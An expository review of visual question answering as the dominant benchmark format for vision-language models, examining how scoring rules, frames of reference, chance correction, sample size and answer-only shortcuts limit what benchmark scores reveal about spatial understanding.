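# Visual question answering as the standard test of vision-language models, and what it misses about spatial understanding

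## Visual question answering and how it became the standard test

Visual question answering (VQA) tests computer vision by giving a model an image or video with a question about it and scoring the model's answer against a reference answer. The format dates from the mid-2010s and is now the most common test of visual understanding in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Researchers and developers also rely on it for claims about spatial understanding, a model's grasp of where objects are and how they are arranged.

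### What a vision-language model takes in and gives out

Most well-known commercial AI models are VLMs in this sense. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which describes the model and reports its test results, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output.

*Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated to cover the models of 2026, describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and a projector maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model processes the image and the question as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. The newest model families use a single network trained on all kinds of input from the start, but most still output only text.

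The amount of image detail that reaches the language model depends on a setting. Users of Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* can represent an image with from 70 to 1,120 tokens (the units that the language model processes), and the developer recommends the higher settings for small print. Two scores for the same model may therefore differ because one evaluator used fewer tokens per image.

### One test item, from image to score

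A photograph of a desk, taken from the chair, shows a mug on the left, a laptop in the middle, a lamp on the right, and a phone in front of the laptop. A test item consists of this photograph, a question, and a reference answer that the model does not receive. The evaluator's program sends the model the photograph and the question, usually with an instruction about the form of the reply. It then extracts the answer from the model's reply, compares it with the reference, and records a score. The benchmark score is the average over all items.

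In the yes/no format, the question might be "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?", with "yes" as the reference answer. The program looks for "yes" or "no" in the model's response and records 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. If "yes" is the right answer for half the items, random guessing scores 50% on average.

In a multiple-choice version, the question would be which object stands to the left of the laptop, with the options (A) the lamp, (B) the phone, (C) the mug and (D) a stapler. The program would only have to compare one letter, and a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

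When the answer is a count, such as the number of objects on a desk, an exact comparison works well once the scoring program treats "four" and "4" as the same answer. It works badly for measurements, because hardly anyone could state the distance from the mug to the lamp to the exact centimetre. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit based on the relative error.

Free-text answers are the hardest to score. If the question is "Where is the phone?" and the reference answer is "in front of the laptop", a model that answers "on the desk" gets no credit, even if the phone is there. Some evaluators loosen the comparison and accept an answer if one string contains the other. Others use a second language model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing. Li and colleagues report that such judges agree with human raters better than any string comparison does, but that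 their verdicts can change when the provider updates the judge or someone rewords its instructions.

Even extracting the final answer from a model's response takes some care. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B, published in August 2026 by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, includes results on MathVision, a visual mathematics test. The team gave its own model a fixed instruction to put the final answer in a box. It tested the other models both with and without that instruction and reported the higher score.

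### From the Visual Turing Test to the 2015 dataset

Older standard tests in computer vision required a label or a box. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) traces the history from ImageNet, where a model names what a photograph shows, and from PASCAL VOC, a yearly challenge that ran from 2005 to 2012. In one VOC task, a model drew a box around each object, and a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The field therefore had a standard way to score how well a model locates objects before question answering became the standard test.

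The Visual Turing Test, which Donald Geman and three colleagues published in March 2015, tested vision systems with questions instead of bounding boxes. A program gives the system a sequence of yes/no questions about a street scene. The first questions cover whether, for example, there is a person in a certain region and whether there is only one. Once an object has been singled out, the questions move to its attributes and then to its relations with other objects, such as whether it is closer to the camera than another object or hides part of it. A human operator provides the correct answers and rejects ambiguous questions.

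Most importantly, the answer to each question had to be unpredictable. The program uses annotated training images to estimate the probability of a "yes", given the correct answers to the earlier questions, and asks the question only if that probability is close to one half. A system that ignored the image would do little better than chance. This design limited the test to a narrow vocabulary and questions built from templates.

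Two months later, *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) dropped the templates and let online workers ask whatever they liked. The workers wrote three questions about each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. The Visual Turing Test had used 2,591 images. Ten other workers answered each question, which produced about ten million answers to more than 760,000 questions. Of the questions about photographs, 38% had a yes/no answer and 12% had a number as the answer.

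Agrawal and colleagues asked the workers who wrote the questions to stump an imaginary smart robot, and told them that, among other abilities, "it knows where the objects are". A writer who took this seriously had little reason to ask a plain question about location. In the finished dataset, about 3% of the questions about photographs begin with "where".

### The consensus score

Ten people rarely give ten identical answers, so Agrawal and colleagues scored each answer by how many of the annotators had given it:

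score = min(number of people who gave the answer / 3, 1)

Before comparing answers, the scoring program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles. A model that answers "left" earns 2/3 if two of the ten annotators said "left", and full marks if at least three did.

According to a footnote, the official score is an average over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out, which changes these numbers slightly. This puts machines on the same footing as a human annotator, who can only be compared with the other nine. With two "left" answers, eight of the ten groups contain both and give 2/3, while the other two contain one and give 1/3, so the average is 0.60. Anyone who reimplements the score from the short formula will get results that are a little too high.

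| Annotators (of 10) who gave the answer | Short formula | Averaged over groups of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scoring rule can give full marks to contradictory answers, as when five annotators say "left" and five say "right". *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a review of the early datasets, reports that a program that answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions, when the ideal would be about 50%. Part of the excess arises because "yes" makes up about 59% of the yes/no answers. The rest presumably comes from the rule that three matching votes are enough for full marks.

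People who saw the photograph scored about 96% on questions that begin with "is the", but only 44% on questions that begin with "where". Some "where" questions, such as where the picture was taken, can be hard in themselves. But much of the gap probably arises because people word locations in many ways, and exact string matching treats "table" and "on table" as different answers. A low score on free-text location questions is therefore weak evidence that a person or model doesn't know where the object is.

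Agrawal and colleagues considered softer measures but rejected them, partly because measures based on word similarity tend to put "left" and "right" close together, since the two words occur in similar contexts. That would have made such measures unusable for spatial questions.

The best model in "VQA: Visual Question Answering" (2015) scored 58% on open-ended questions, compared with 83% for people. A model given the questions without the images still scored about 50%.

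### Why the format spread

In 2015 the rival task was captioning, where a model describes a whole image in a sentence. Agrawal and colleagues objected that a model could write a passable caption from a rough idea of the scene and some statistics about word order, and that no automatic score for captions agreed well with human judgement. Question answering almost completely solved the scoring problem, because 89% of the answers were a single word.

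The format gained another advantage when VLMs arrived, because every VLM accepts an image with a question and returns text. An evaluator can write a test once and run it on any VLM, including one that a company offers only through a paid interface, with no access to the model's internals. By contrast, object detectors output boxes and other vision systems output outlines, so a test written for one kind needs extra work to run on the other.

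Visual question answering also takes less computation than testing a model in a simulated world. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj rate the computation required by different generations of tests. They rate the generation of the 2015 dataset "moderate" and the later expert-level question sets "high", because a large language model has to generate the answers. They rate tests in which a model plans and acts in a simulated world "very high", because these require simulating physics.

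New questions are also easy to make. For MMMU, a widely used benchmark of university-level questions with images, 50 students gathered existing questions from textbooks and lecture materials. Other teams have a language model write questions from captions, then ask people to check all of them or a sample. Li and colleagues warn that questions written this way tend to require little looking at the image, which is unsurprising if the model had only the captions.

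Readers can also compare published results across models and developers. Gemma 4 31B's model card and the card Qwen published for its rival model, Qwen3.6-27B, both list Gemma's score on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, as 76.9%. A reader can therefore compare the two companies' models without running them, but only if the test conditions match. On a visual reasoning test called BabyVision, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% by itself and 85.6% with a code interpreter, which lets the model run programs while it works on the answer.

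### How dominant it is in 2026

Li and colleagues sorted VLM benchmarks by how they are scored and found that most use yes/no or multiple-choice questions, mainly because these are the easiest to evaluate. Roughly nine of the fourteen benchmark categories in their overview of the field consist mostly of questions with short answers. The other five cover image generation, the physical realism of generated images and video, screen control, robotics and simulated worlds.

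Model cards show which tests developers choose to report. The table below sorts the vision benchmarks from five 2026 model releases, with chart, document and video comprehension counted as question answering. The earliest row comes from Anthropic, which reported multimodal tests for Claude Opus 4.6 in a separate section, and the latest from Google DeepMind's published results for Gemini 4.

| Release | Question answering | Other output from given images | Acting on screens, using tools or coding |
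|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 3 | 0 | listed separately |
| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 31B (April) | 3 | 1 (document transcription) | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash (August) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen, Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 5 | 1 (document transcription) | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 (November) | 1 (charts) | 1 (similarity score) | 2, listed separately |

The claim that VLMs are mostly tested with questions fits the first two rows, but it fits the later ones less and less. Qwen's cards show this change within one family of models. In April, Qwen reported at least 14 question-answering benchmarks for Qwen3.6-27B. Four months later it reported five, and most of the vision results came from tasks such as operating a desktop computer, using a phone or building a web page from a design. The only entry for Gemini 4 that isn't question answering is Blueprint-Bench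 2, which scores the model's output by its similarity to a reference rather than as right or wrong.

OpenAI made a similar choice in September, giving computer use its own prominent section on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The page also quotes the makers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out unfamiliar environments by acting in them. They found that Astra used actions more efficiently than their human baseline on 96% of the levels.

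Question answering is still the standard way to test what a model understands of an image it is given, and most published benchmarks work this way. But it no longer dominates the results that the largest developers report for their newest models.

The shift helps only somewhat if you want to know about spatial understanding. An agent that operates a computer has to find a button on a flat screen and click on it. This tests location, but the agent never has to work out that a mug stands behind a laptop. Robot simulators do test such things, and Li and colleagues list a dozen or so, but none of the five releases in the table reports a result from one. The Qwen3.8 card has a row for "embodied intelligence", the ability to deal with a physical environment, but the benchmark in that row, ERQA, is a set of questions.

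Qwen's April card lists two benchmarks that require boxes or points as answers, along with several sets of questions, under the heading "Spatial Intelligence". Qwen3.6-27B scored 97.8% on one of these sets, CountBench, which tests object counting, and 62.5% on another, ERQA. A reader who sees only the heading cannot tell which of these abilities a developer means.

### Relations, configurations and what an answer can support

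A spatial relation is how one object is placed relative to another, such as left of, behind or nearer than. On the desk described earlier, the mug is to the left of the laptop, and the phone is in front of it. An object configuration is the full arrangement of a set of objects, which for the desk means the positions of the mug, laptop, lamp and phone together.

Most spatial questions ask about a relation between objects, and many different arrangements can satisfy the same relation. If a desk holds a mug, a laptop, a lamp and a phone, and the mug is to the left of the laptop, then moving the lamp to the far left of the desk and the phone behind the laptop doesn't change the answer to "Is the mug to the left of the laptop?" It is still "yes". Even without the phone, the other three objects can stand in a row in six orders, and the mug is to the left of the laptop in three of them.

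A model may also arrive at "yes" in several ways. It may have represented the whole desk correctly, located only the mug and the laptop, or guessed, with an even chance of being right. The evaluator's program records a 1 in each case, but somebody who wants to use the model to tidy the desk or guide a robot arm across it needs to know which case it was. The question is what we can infer about a model's spatial understanding from its correct answers.

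## Writing and scoring questions about space

What we can conclude from a correct answer depends on how the question was written and how replies are scored. VSI-Bench, a set of over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes, is a good example because *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of its construction, and several later studies reused the questions.

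### From scanned rooms to a question set

A question writer who has only a photograph must judge by eye whether a lamp is nearer to the bed or to the door. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing rooms that other researchers had already reconstructed in 3D. They took 150 videos from ARKitScenes, 88 from ScanNet and 50 from ScanNet++, three public collections that together cover homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Labelled boxes mark where the objects are in each reconstruction, so a program can compute the distance between two objects.

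The team merged the three sets of labels into one vocabulary. It also dropped rare categories and very small objects, because it wanted to test spatial ability more than visual perception. A VSI-Bench score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reasons about the space around small objects like keys or cables.

The next decision was what to ask. VSI-Bench has eight tasks:

| Task | What the model has to give | Form of the answer |
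|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many chairs the room contains | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of four objects is closest to the TV | Choice |
| Relative direction | Where an object is for someone standing at a second object and facing a third | Choice |
| Route plan | The missing turns in a route through the room | Choice |
| Object size | The longest side of an object, in centimetres | Number |
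| Room size | The floor area, in square metres | Number |
| Absolute distance | The distance between two objects, in metres | Number |
| Appearance order | The order in which four objects first appear in the video | Choice |

Yang and colleagues call the first four tasks "configurational", though none of them requires the position of every object at once.

Questions about relations, distances and viewpoints require different information. To say whether a mug is to the left of a laptop in a photograph, a model may need only the positions of the two objects in the image. To estimate a distance in metres, it also needs a sense of scale. The image alone doesn't supply this, since a doll's house photographed from close up can look like a real house photographed from further away. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (also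 known as EASI) that such estimates are ambiguous without information about the camera. A model has to rely on the usual sizes of familiar objects. A question from another person's viewpoint doesn't require a distance in metres, but the model has to know the layout of the scene and work out how it looks from that person's position.

For seven of the eight tasks, a program filled in question templates with the names of objects and computed the answers. People wrote the questions for the eighth task, which was about routes. To find the distance between a kettle and a suitcase, the program spread points evenly through the box around each object and took the shortest distance between a point in one box and a point in the other. The boxes only approximate the objects. A bin under a table lies inside the table's box, so the computed distance between them is almost zero even if they don't touch.

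A question can be unfair even when its reference answer is computed correctly. If the chair is 1.52 m from the TV and the stool is 1.55 m away, hardly any viewer could tell which is closer. The team therefore discarded a relative-distance question if any two of the four options differed by less than 15 cm, or by less than 30 cm in rooms larger than 40 square metres. It also discarded direction questions in which the object was too close to the boundary between two answers. These rules make the reference answers easier to defend, but they remove the finest distinctions from the test, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can notice a difference of 10 cm.

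Reviewers then answered the questions without seeing the reference answers and flagged any they believed to be wrong. The team looked for the cause of each flag and either removed the question or corrected the underlying data, template or rule, which could fix every question with the same fault.

### What people and models scored on VSI-Bench

To get a human baseline, Yang and colleagues drew 400 questions, 50 from each task, gave people unlimited time, and let them rewatch the video as often as they wanted. People averaged 79%, 33 points more than the best of the 15 models tested, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored between 94% and 100% on the configurational tasks and appearance order. Their lead over Gemini was much smaller on the three measurement tasks.

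Test conditions differed between the people and the models, and from one model to another. GPT-4o received 16 still frames from each video and the open-source models received 32, while the Gemini models received the whole video. The team's own check found that the number of frames made little difference, but anyone who repeats the test should report how many frames each model received.

The team also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its answers and reviewed 163 of its errors by hand. They attributed about 71% of these errors to faulty spatial reasoning (mistakes about spatial relations or changes of viewpoint) and the rest to causes such as misidentified objects or faulty logic. The explanations may not show how the model reached its answers, because it wrote them afterward.

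Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the average score by about 4 points. Cai and colleagues later found no consistent effect among 2025 models. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37% with the original instruction and 30% when asked to reason step by step. The same request raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a different benchmark, CoreCognition, by about 4 points. So a difference of several points between two published scores may come from the wording of the instruction.

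In the same evaluation, GPT-5 scored 55% on VSI-Bench with the original questions, instruction and scoring. A later version of the benchmark removed some of the answer patterns that a model could exploit. In October 2026, *From Sight to Foresight* reported that SpatialMind, a model built for spatial prediction, scored 52.1 on the measurement tasks and 52.4 on the spatiotemporal part. These were the highest scores among the models it compared, although people find the spatiotemporal questions easy.

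### How "left of the chair" changes with the viewpoint

In a photograph, a chair faces the camera and a lamp stands beside it, on the left side of the image. A person at the left edge looks right, towards the lamp and the chair beyond it. The camera points north. Is the lamp to the left of the chair?

| Frame of reference | Where the lamp is |
|---|---|
| The camera's | To the left of the chair |
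| The chair's own, as for someone sitting in it | To the right of the chair |
| The person's at the left edge | In front of the chair |
| A map's | West of the chair |

Each row of the table is correct in its own frame of reference, the viewpoint from which "left" or "front" is judged. A question that doesn't specify the frame also tests whether the model happens to choose the same one as the question writer.

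Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, tested this choice of viewpoint with computer-generated scenes. In one kind of scene, a basketball moves in ten-degree steps around an object with a clear front, such as a car, a chair or a dog. A woman stands nearby, facing right. The model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the car. Each question either leaves the viewpoint open or specifies the camera's, the woman's or the car's.

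When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models mostly answered from the camera's position, as English speakers tend to do. These were GPT-4o, InternLM-XComposer2, MiniCPM-V, GLaMM and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The other three, mBLIP and two sizes of InstructBLIP, showed no clear preference, and InstructBLIP often misreported which objects were present.

Naming a viewpoint other than the camera's barely helped the models. When the question specified the camera's viewpoint, InternLM-XComposer2 answered 86% correctly and GPT-4o 78%. When it specified the woman's or the car's, all nine models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o averaged 60% over the three viewpoints, which implies an average of about 51% on the woman's and the car's. A benchmark with only camera-view questions would not have revealed this gap.

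The meaning of "in front of" also varies by language when the reference object has no front of its own. English speakers say that one ball is in front of another if it is nearer to them. Hausa speakers usually say that the ball further away is in front. Tamil speakers typically use "in front of" as English speakers do, but swap left and right. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 109 languages and found that its answers in Hausa and Tamil fitted the English convention best. An evaluator who translates a spatial question set therefore has to check the reference answers too, because a correct translation can change which answer is right.

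Question writers can remove most of the ambiguity by placing an imaginary observer in the scene. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with coordinates. The observer stands at a bookshelf at (1.2, 0.5) and faces a window at (1.2, 3.5), and the model must identify the direction of a sofa at (3.2, 1.5). The sofa is 2.0 units to the observer's right and 1.0 ahead, which puts it arctan(2.0 / 1.0), or about 63 degrees, clockwise from the window. The program labels angles from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees "front-right", so the reference answer is "front-right".

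The sofa is only about four degrees from the next label. If its second coordinate were 1.3 instead of 1.5, the angle would be 68 degrees and the answer would be "right". The benchmark handles such cases by restricting the wrong options. When the answer is "front-right", neither "front" nor "right" can be a wrong option. Here, the wrong options are "left", "back" and "front-left". This is fair to a model that places the sofa almost directly to the right. But it also makes the question easier, because only one option contains the word "right", so a model that identifies the correct side can answer correctly without identifying whether the sofa is ahead or behind.

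ViewSpatial-Bench has more than 5,700 questions, about half from the camera's viewpoint and half from a person's. GPT-4o scored 35.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32.6%, while random guessing would score 26.3%. Li and colleagues report that models did better on questions from the camera's viewpoint. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 43,000 new examples and reported an improvement of 46% on the benchmark. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format, since they generated most of the training examples with the same program and templates as the test.

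Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in stronger models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Seed 1.6 and several Qwen and InternVL models on eight spatial benchmarks, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score. GPT-5 had the highest average, 43, while people averaged 86. The gaps often exceeded 30 points in four kinds of task: taking another perspective, reconstructing an object from limited views, folding or assembling shapes, and reasoning in several steps. Perspective-taking was the most widespread problem, with gaps of up to 80 points on one benchmark, MMSI.

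On VSI-Bench in the same study, GPT-5 scored 52 on relative distance but only 14 on relative direction, which requires the model to adopt an observer's position. People scored about 93 on both. GPT-5 did better than people on object size, 74 to 60, but a model can do well on that task by relying on typical sizes, such as the usual length of a sofa, without measuring much in the video. An average over all eight tasks would hide both GPT-5's strength on size and its weakness on direction.

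Direction was still a problem a year later. In *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of spatial changes, direction and distance were the hardest relations. Models trained specifically for spatial tasks, including SenseNova-SI-1.2 and Cambrian-S-7B, scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, compared with 25.9% for guessing.

### Partial credit for measurements

Yang and colleagues introduced mean relative accuracy (MRA) for answers that are numbers. The scoring program first computes the relative error:

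relative error = |answer − true value| / true value

It then compares the error with ten limits: 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and so on down to 0.05. The score is the fraction of those limits that the error falls below.

If a table is 2.00 m long and the model answers 1.68 m, the relative error is 0.32 / 2.00 = 0.16. This is below the seven limits from 0.50 to 0.20, but not below 0.15, 0.10 or 0.05, so the answer scores 0.7. An answer within 5% of the truth scores 1, and an answer that is wrong by half or more scores 0.

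The formula penalizes overestimates more than underestimates that are off by the same factor. For the same table, an answer of 3.00 m is too large by a factor of 1.5 and scores 0, while an answer of 1.33 m is too small by the same factor and scores 0.4. A model that tends to guess low therefore has a slight advantage over one that tends to guess high.

VSI-Bench also uses MRA to score counts, so being off by one lowers the score more when there are fewer objects. A model that reports three chairs when there are two has a relative error of 0.5 and scores 0. It scores 0.5 for reporting five chairs when there are four, and 0.8 for reporting eleven when there are ten.

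An average MRA also doesn't show what share of the answers was good. People averaged about 47 out of 100 on the absolute-distance questions in VSI-Bench. They could have been off by about a quarter on every question, or nearly perfect on half the questions and far off on the rest. The difference matters to someone who wants a robot to reach for a cup, and evaluators can show which pattern occurred by publishing the distribution of errors along with the average.

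### Correcting for chance

A score of 40% is poor on a yes/no test and respectable on a test with ten options. Cai and colleagues therefore rescaled multiple-choice scores with a formula from an earlier benchmark, SITE:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the accuracy that random guessing would give. With four options per question, r is 0.25. If the number of options varies between questions, r is the average of one divided by the number of options.

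*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the hardest recent four-choice tests. The model sees four views of a computer-generated room. Three show the room unchanged, and the fourth shows it after a change, such as moving or rotating a chair or swapping two objects. The model has to say which view doesn't fit and explain why.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 39.7% of the 1,000 questions correctly. Its chance-corrected accuracy is (0.397 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20. Ten people, each answering a share of the questions, got 83.3% right, for a chance-corrected accuracy of (0.833 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.78.

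| | Accuracy | Chance-corrected | Correct with a valid explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3% | 0.78 | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 39.7% | 0.20 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 24.2% | −0.01 | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.6% | −0.06 | 11.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19.3% | −0.08 | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.7% | −0.08 | 11.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14.3% | −0.14 | 8.0% |

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is well ahead of the others here. The other five all score below zero on the corrected scale, although random guessing should score near zero. They do so because of how Cao and colleagues chose the views. In one of their examples, a basketball is missing from two of the four views. One shows the empty place where the ball should be, while in the other the ball is out of the frame. A model that compares the pictures without working out where each camera stood may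 well choose the wrong one. During development, far more of the models' errors fell on these decoy views than on the ordinary unchanged views.

The team then took a set of development questions and replaced the decoys with a clear frontal view of the scene. GPT-6 Astra Pro reached 100% on swapped and deleted objects, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. So the models can often detect a change when the views are easy to compare, but fail when they have to relate different viewpoints.

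A negative score can also result from cutting off a model's responses. Grok 4 scored −7 out of 100 on SpatialViz, one of the benchmarks in the evaluation by Cai and colleagues, because it tended to write very long chains of reasoning. The evaluators cut off its responses at 16,384 tokens and counted the unfinished ones as wrong. Anyone who finds a score below chance should read the raw responses before drawing conclusions about spatial ability.

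The overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the test includes. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 0.20 overall, but it found the odd view 92% of the time when two objects had changed places and only 7% of the time when an object had been rotated. People scored 97% and 76% on the same two kinds of question. Rotations make up more than a third of the test.

The last column of the table shows a stricter score. Human graders read the explanation for every correct choice and accepted the choice only if the explanation cited real and sufficient evidence in the images. They rejected 404 of the six models' 1,368 correct choices. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on rotations, 9.5%, but gave a valid explanation on only 1.2% of them. Reading the explanations can identify which answers lack support, whereas chance correction estimates how much of an average score could come from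 guessing.

Correcting scores for chance also makes gaps look larger. On MMSI, people scored 97.2% and GPT-5 scored 40.1%, a gap of 57 points. When Cai and colleagues corrected these scores for chance, the gap grew to 76 points. Gaps from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same scale.

Random guessing isn't always the right baseline either. In a set of 201 questions that Cao and colleagues kept aside for testing trained models, the correct view was B in 59 cases. A program that always answers "B" would score 29.4%, or 0.06 after correction. Yang and colleagues report two baselines, one that chooses at random and one that always gives the most frequent answer for each task.

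### How far luck can move a score

An evaluator who writes 100 new questions of the same kind will get a slightly different score for the same model. If the questions are independent, 95% of such scores fall within about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of the model's long-run accuracy, where p is that accuracy and n is the number of questions. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 50%, the square root is 0.05, and the margin is 0.098, or about 10 points either way. Two models that score 46% and 54% on such a test may be equally good.

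| Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 14 points |
| 100 | ± 10 points |
| 200 | ± 7 points |
| 400 | ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 3 points |
| 5,000 | ± 1.4 points |

Correcting scores for chance widens the margin of error by the same factor as the differences between scores. On a four-choice test, an accuracy of 50% with a margin of error of 10 points becomes a corrected score of 0.33 with a margin of 0.13.

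The table is probably too optimistic for many spatial benchmarks, because their questions aren't independent. VSI-Bench has about 18 questions for each video, and a model that misunderstands the layout of one room may get several of them wrong. Adding questions about new rooms therefore helps more than adding questions about the same rooms.

Breaking a score down by task makes it less certain because each task has fewer questions. The human baseline for VSI-Bench uses 50 questions per task. If people answer 47 of 50 correctly, or 94%, a 95% confidence interval suited to scores near the top of the scale runs from about 84% to 98%. Fifty questions are more than enough to show that people do better than a model scoring 50%, but too few to distinguish a group of people scoring 90% from one scoring 95%.

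Cao and colleagues report intervals for their training experiment, which used the 201 questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 21.9% before training (interval 16.7% to 28.1%), 33.3% after training on correct answers alone (27.2% to 40.1%), and 41.8% after training on answers with explanations (35.2% to 48.7%). Both kinds of training clearly helped, but it is less certain that the explanations added anything. Because the two trained models answered the same questions, they can be compared with a more sensitive test than comparing the intervals, and that test gave a p-value of 0.064.

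A small test can settle a question if the effect is big enough. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 61% of 100 questions correctly when given the exact position and direction of each camera, compared with 40% when given only advice on how to compare the views. On the 20 questions about moved objects, the camera data raised its score from 4 correct answers to 14. The intervals for those two results, roughly 8% to 42% and 48% to 85%, are wide but don't overlap. This suggests that much of the difficulty with moved objects is working out where the cameras were. With two other sets of written hints, the model scored 44% and 48%, a difference too small to establish with so few questions.

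Luck also affects individual answers, and an evaluator can reduce its effect by asking the same question several times with the options in a different order. Cai and colleagues rotated the options on MMSI and counted a question as correct only if the model got every rotation right. GPT-5's score fell from 42% to 26%, and GPT-5-nano's from 31% to 10%. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, so a single order may be enough for a leaderboard, but it isn't enough to show how often a model can be relied on.

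*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applies a similar idea to statements about a scene. Each true statement has a false counterpart, and the stricter score counts a pair only if the model judges both statements correctly. A model that called every statement true would get half of the statements right but none of the pairs. Qwen3.6-27B, the best model overall, judged 65% of individual statements correctly and got both statements right in 52% of pairs.

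### The same questions with and without options

Multiple-choice options allow lucky guesses, but they also show the model what kind of answer to give and let it eliminate implausible ones. In *SpatiaLab*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by asking 1,400 questions with and without options. The questions cover relative position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and 3D shape. The images come from the web and from photos the team took, and contain an average of 21 objects, more than half of them partly hidden.

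Each multiple-choice question has four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers to open-ended questions, and its verdicts matched the majority verdict of human raters 88% of the time. The human raters sometimes disagreed with one another too.

The average drop across 25 models was 23 percentage points. Wasi and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests alone can overestimate practical spatial reasoning. But some of the drop comes from the loss of lucky guesses, and the formula for chance correction shows roughly how much. The middle column of the table shows their multiple-choice results after this correction. The open answers need no correction, because a random guess would almost never be right.

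| | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, chance-corrected | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.6% | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 54.9% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.3% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.9% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.9% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| SpaceOm (specialised in spatial tasks) | 41.4% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

For GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the drop almost disappears after the correction. For InternVL3.5-72B, the best model on the multiple-choice form, a large part of it remains. The gap between InternVL3.5-72B and GPT-5-mini grows from less than a point with answer options to almost 18 points without them. Someone who used the multiple-choice ranking to choose a model for a job that requires free descriptions of a scene could easily choose the wrong one.

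The correction is rough because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all four options. A model that can rule out two options and then guesses will be right half the time, so its corrected score will include credit for partial knowledge that may not help it answer an open question. This could explain some of InternVL's remaining drop, though the model may also be worse at putting spatial answers into words.

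People's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65, when the answer options were removed, though they could presumably see the scene just as well. Some open questions probably allow several reasonable answers, as the "where" questions in the 2015 VQA dataset did. On open questions about depth and hidden objects, people scored only 50%, so a model that scores 35% on them is closer to human performance than one that scores 35% on questions where people reach 90%.

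Training on one form of question may not carry over to the other. Wasi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose by 11 points on multiple-choice questions and by 1 point on open-ended questions. This is consistent with the model learning to handle the options better without learning much about space. However, the size of the multiple-choice gain is uncertain, because the model's accuracy before training was 26% in this experiment and 41% in the main results, and the choice of questions can hardly explain that difference.

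## Checking that answers depend on the image

A question about a picture tests vision only if the model needs the picture to answer it. The usual check is a blind test, in which the evaluator asks the same questions without the images. Agrawal and colleagues ran one on the 2015 VQA dataset, and a model without the photographs did almost as well as the best model with them. Researchers have since found high text-only scores on some spatial benchmarks, and patterns in others that an ordinary blind test doesn't detect.

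### Two ways to answer without looking

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the image unnecessary in a task meant to measure visual understanding. Some shortcuts come from general knowledge. For example, a model asked how tall the refrigerator in an image is can earn most of the credit by giving the usual height of a refrigerator. Others come from statistical regularities in the question set itself.

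Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReVSI* that 53% of the counting answers in VSI-Bench, the set of questions about videos of scanned rooms, are "2", and that a program that always answers "2" scores 62%. The extra nine points are partial credit, since under mean relative accuracy (MRA) an answer of "2" still earns 0.4 when the true count is three. On the same questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and Gemini 3 Pro 45%, so both would have scored higher by ignoring the video and always answering "2".

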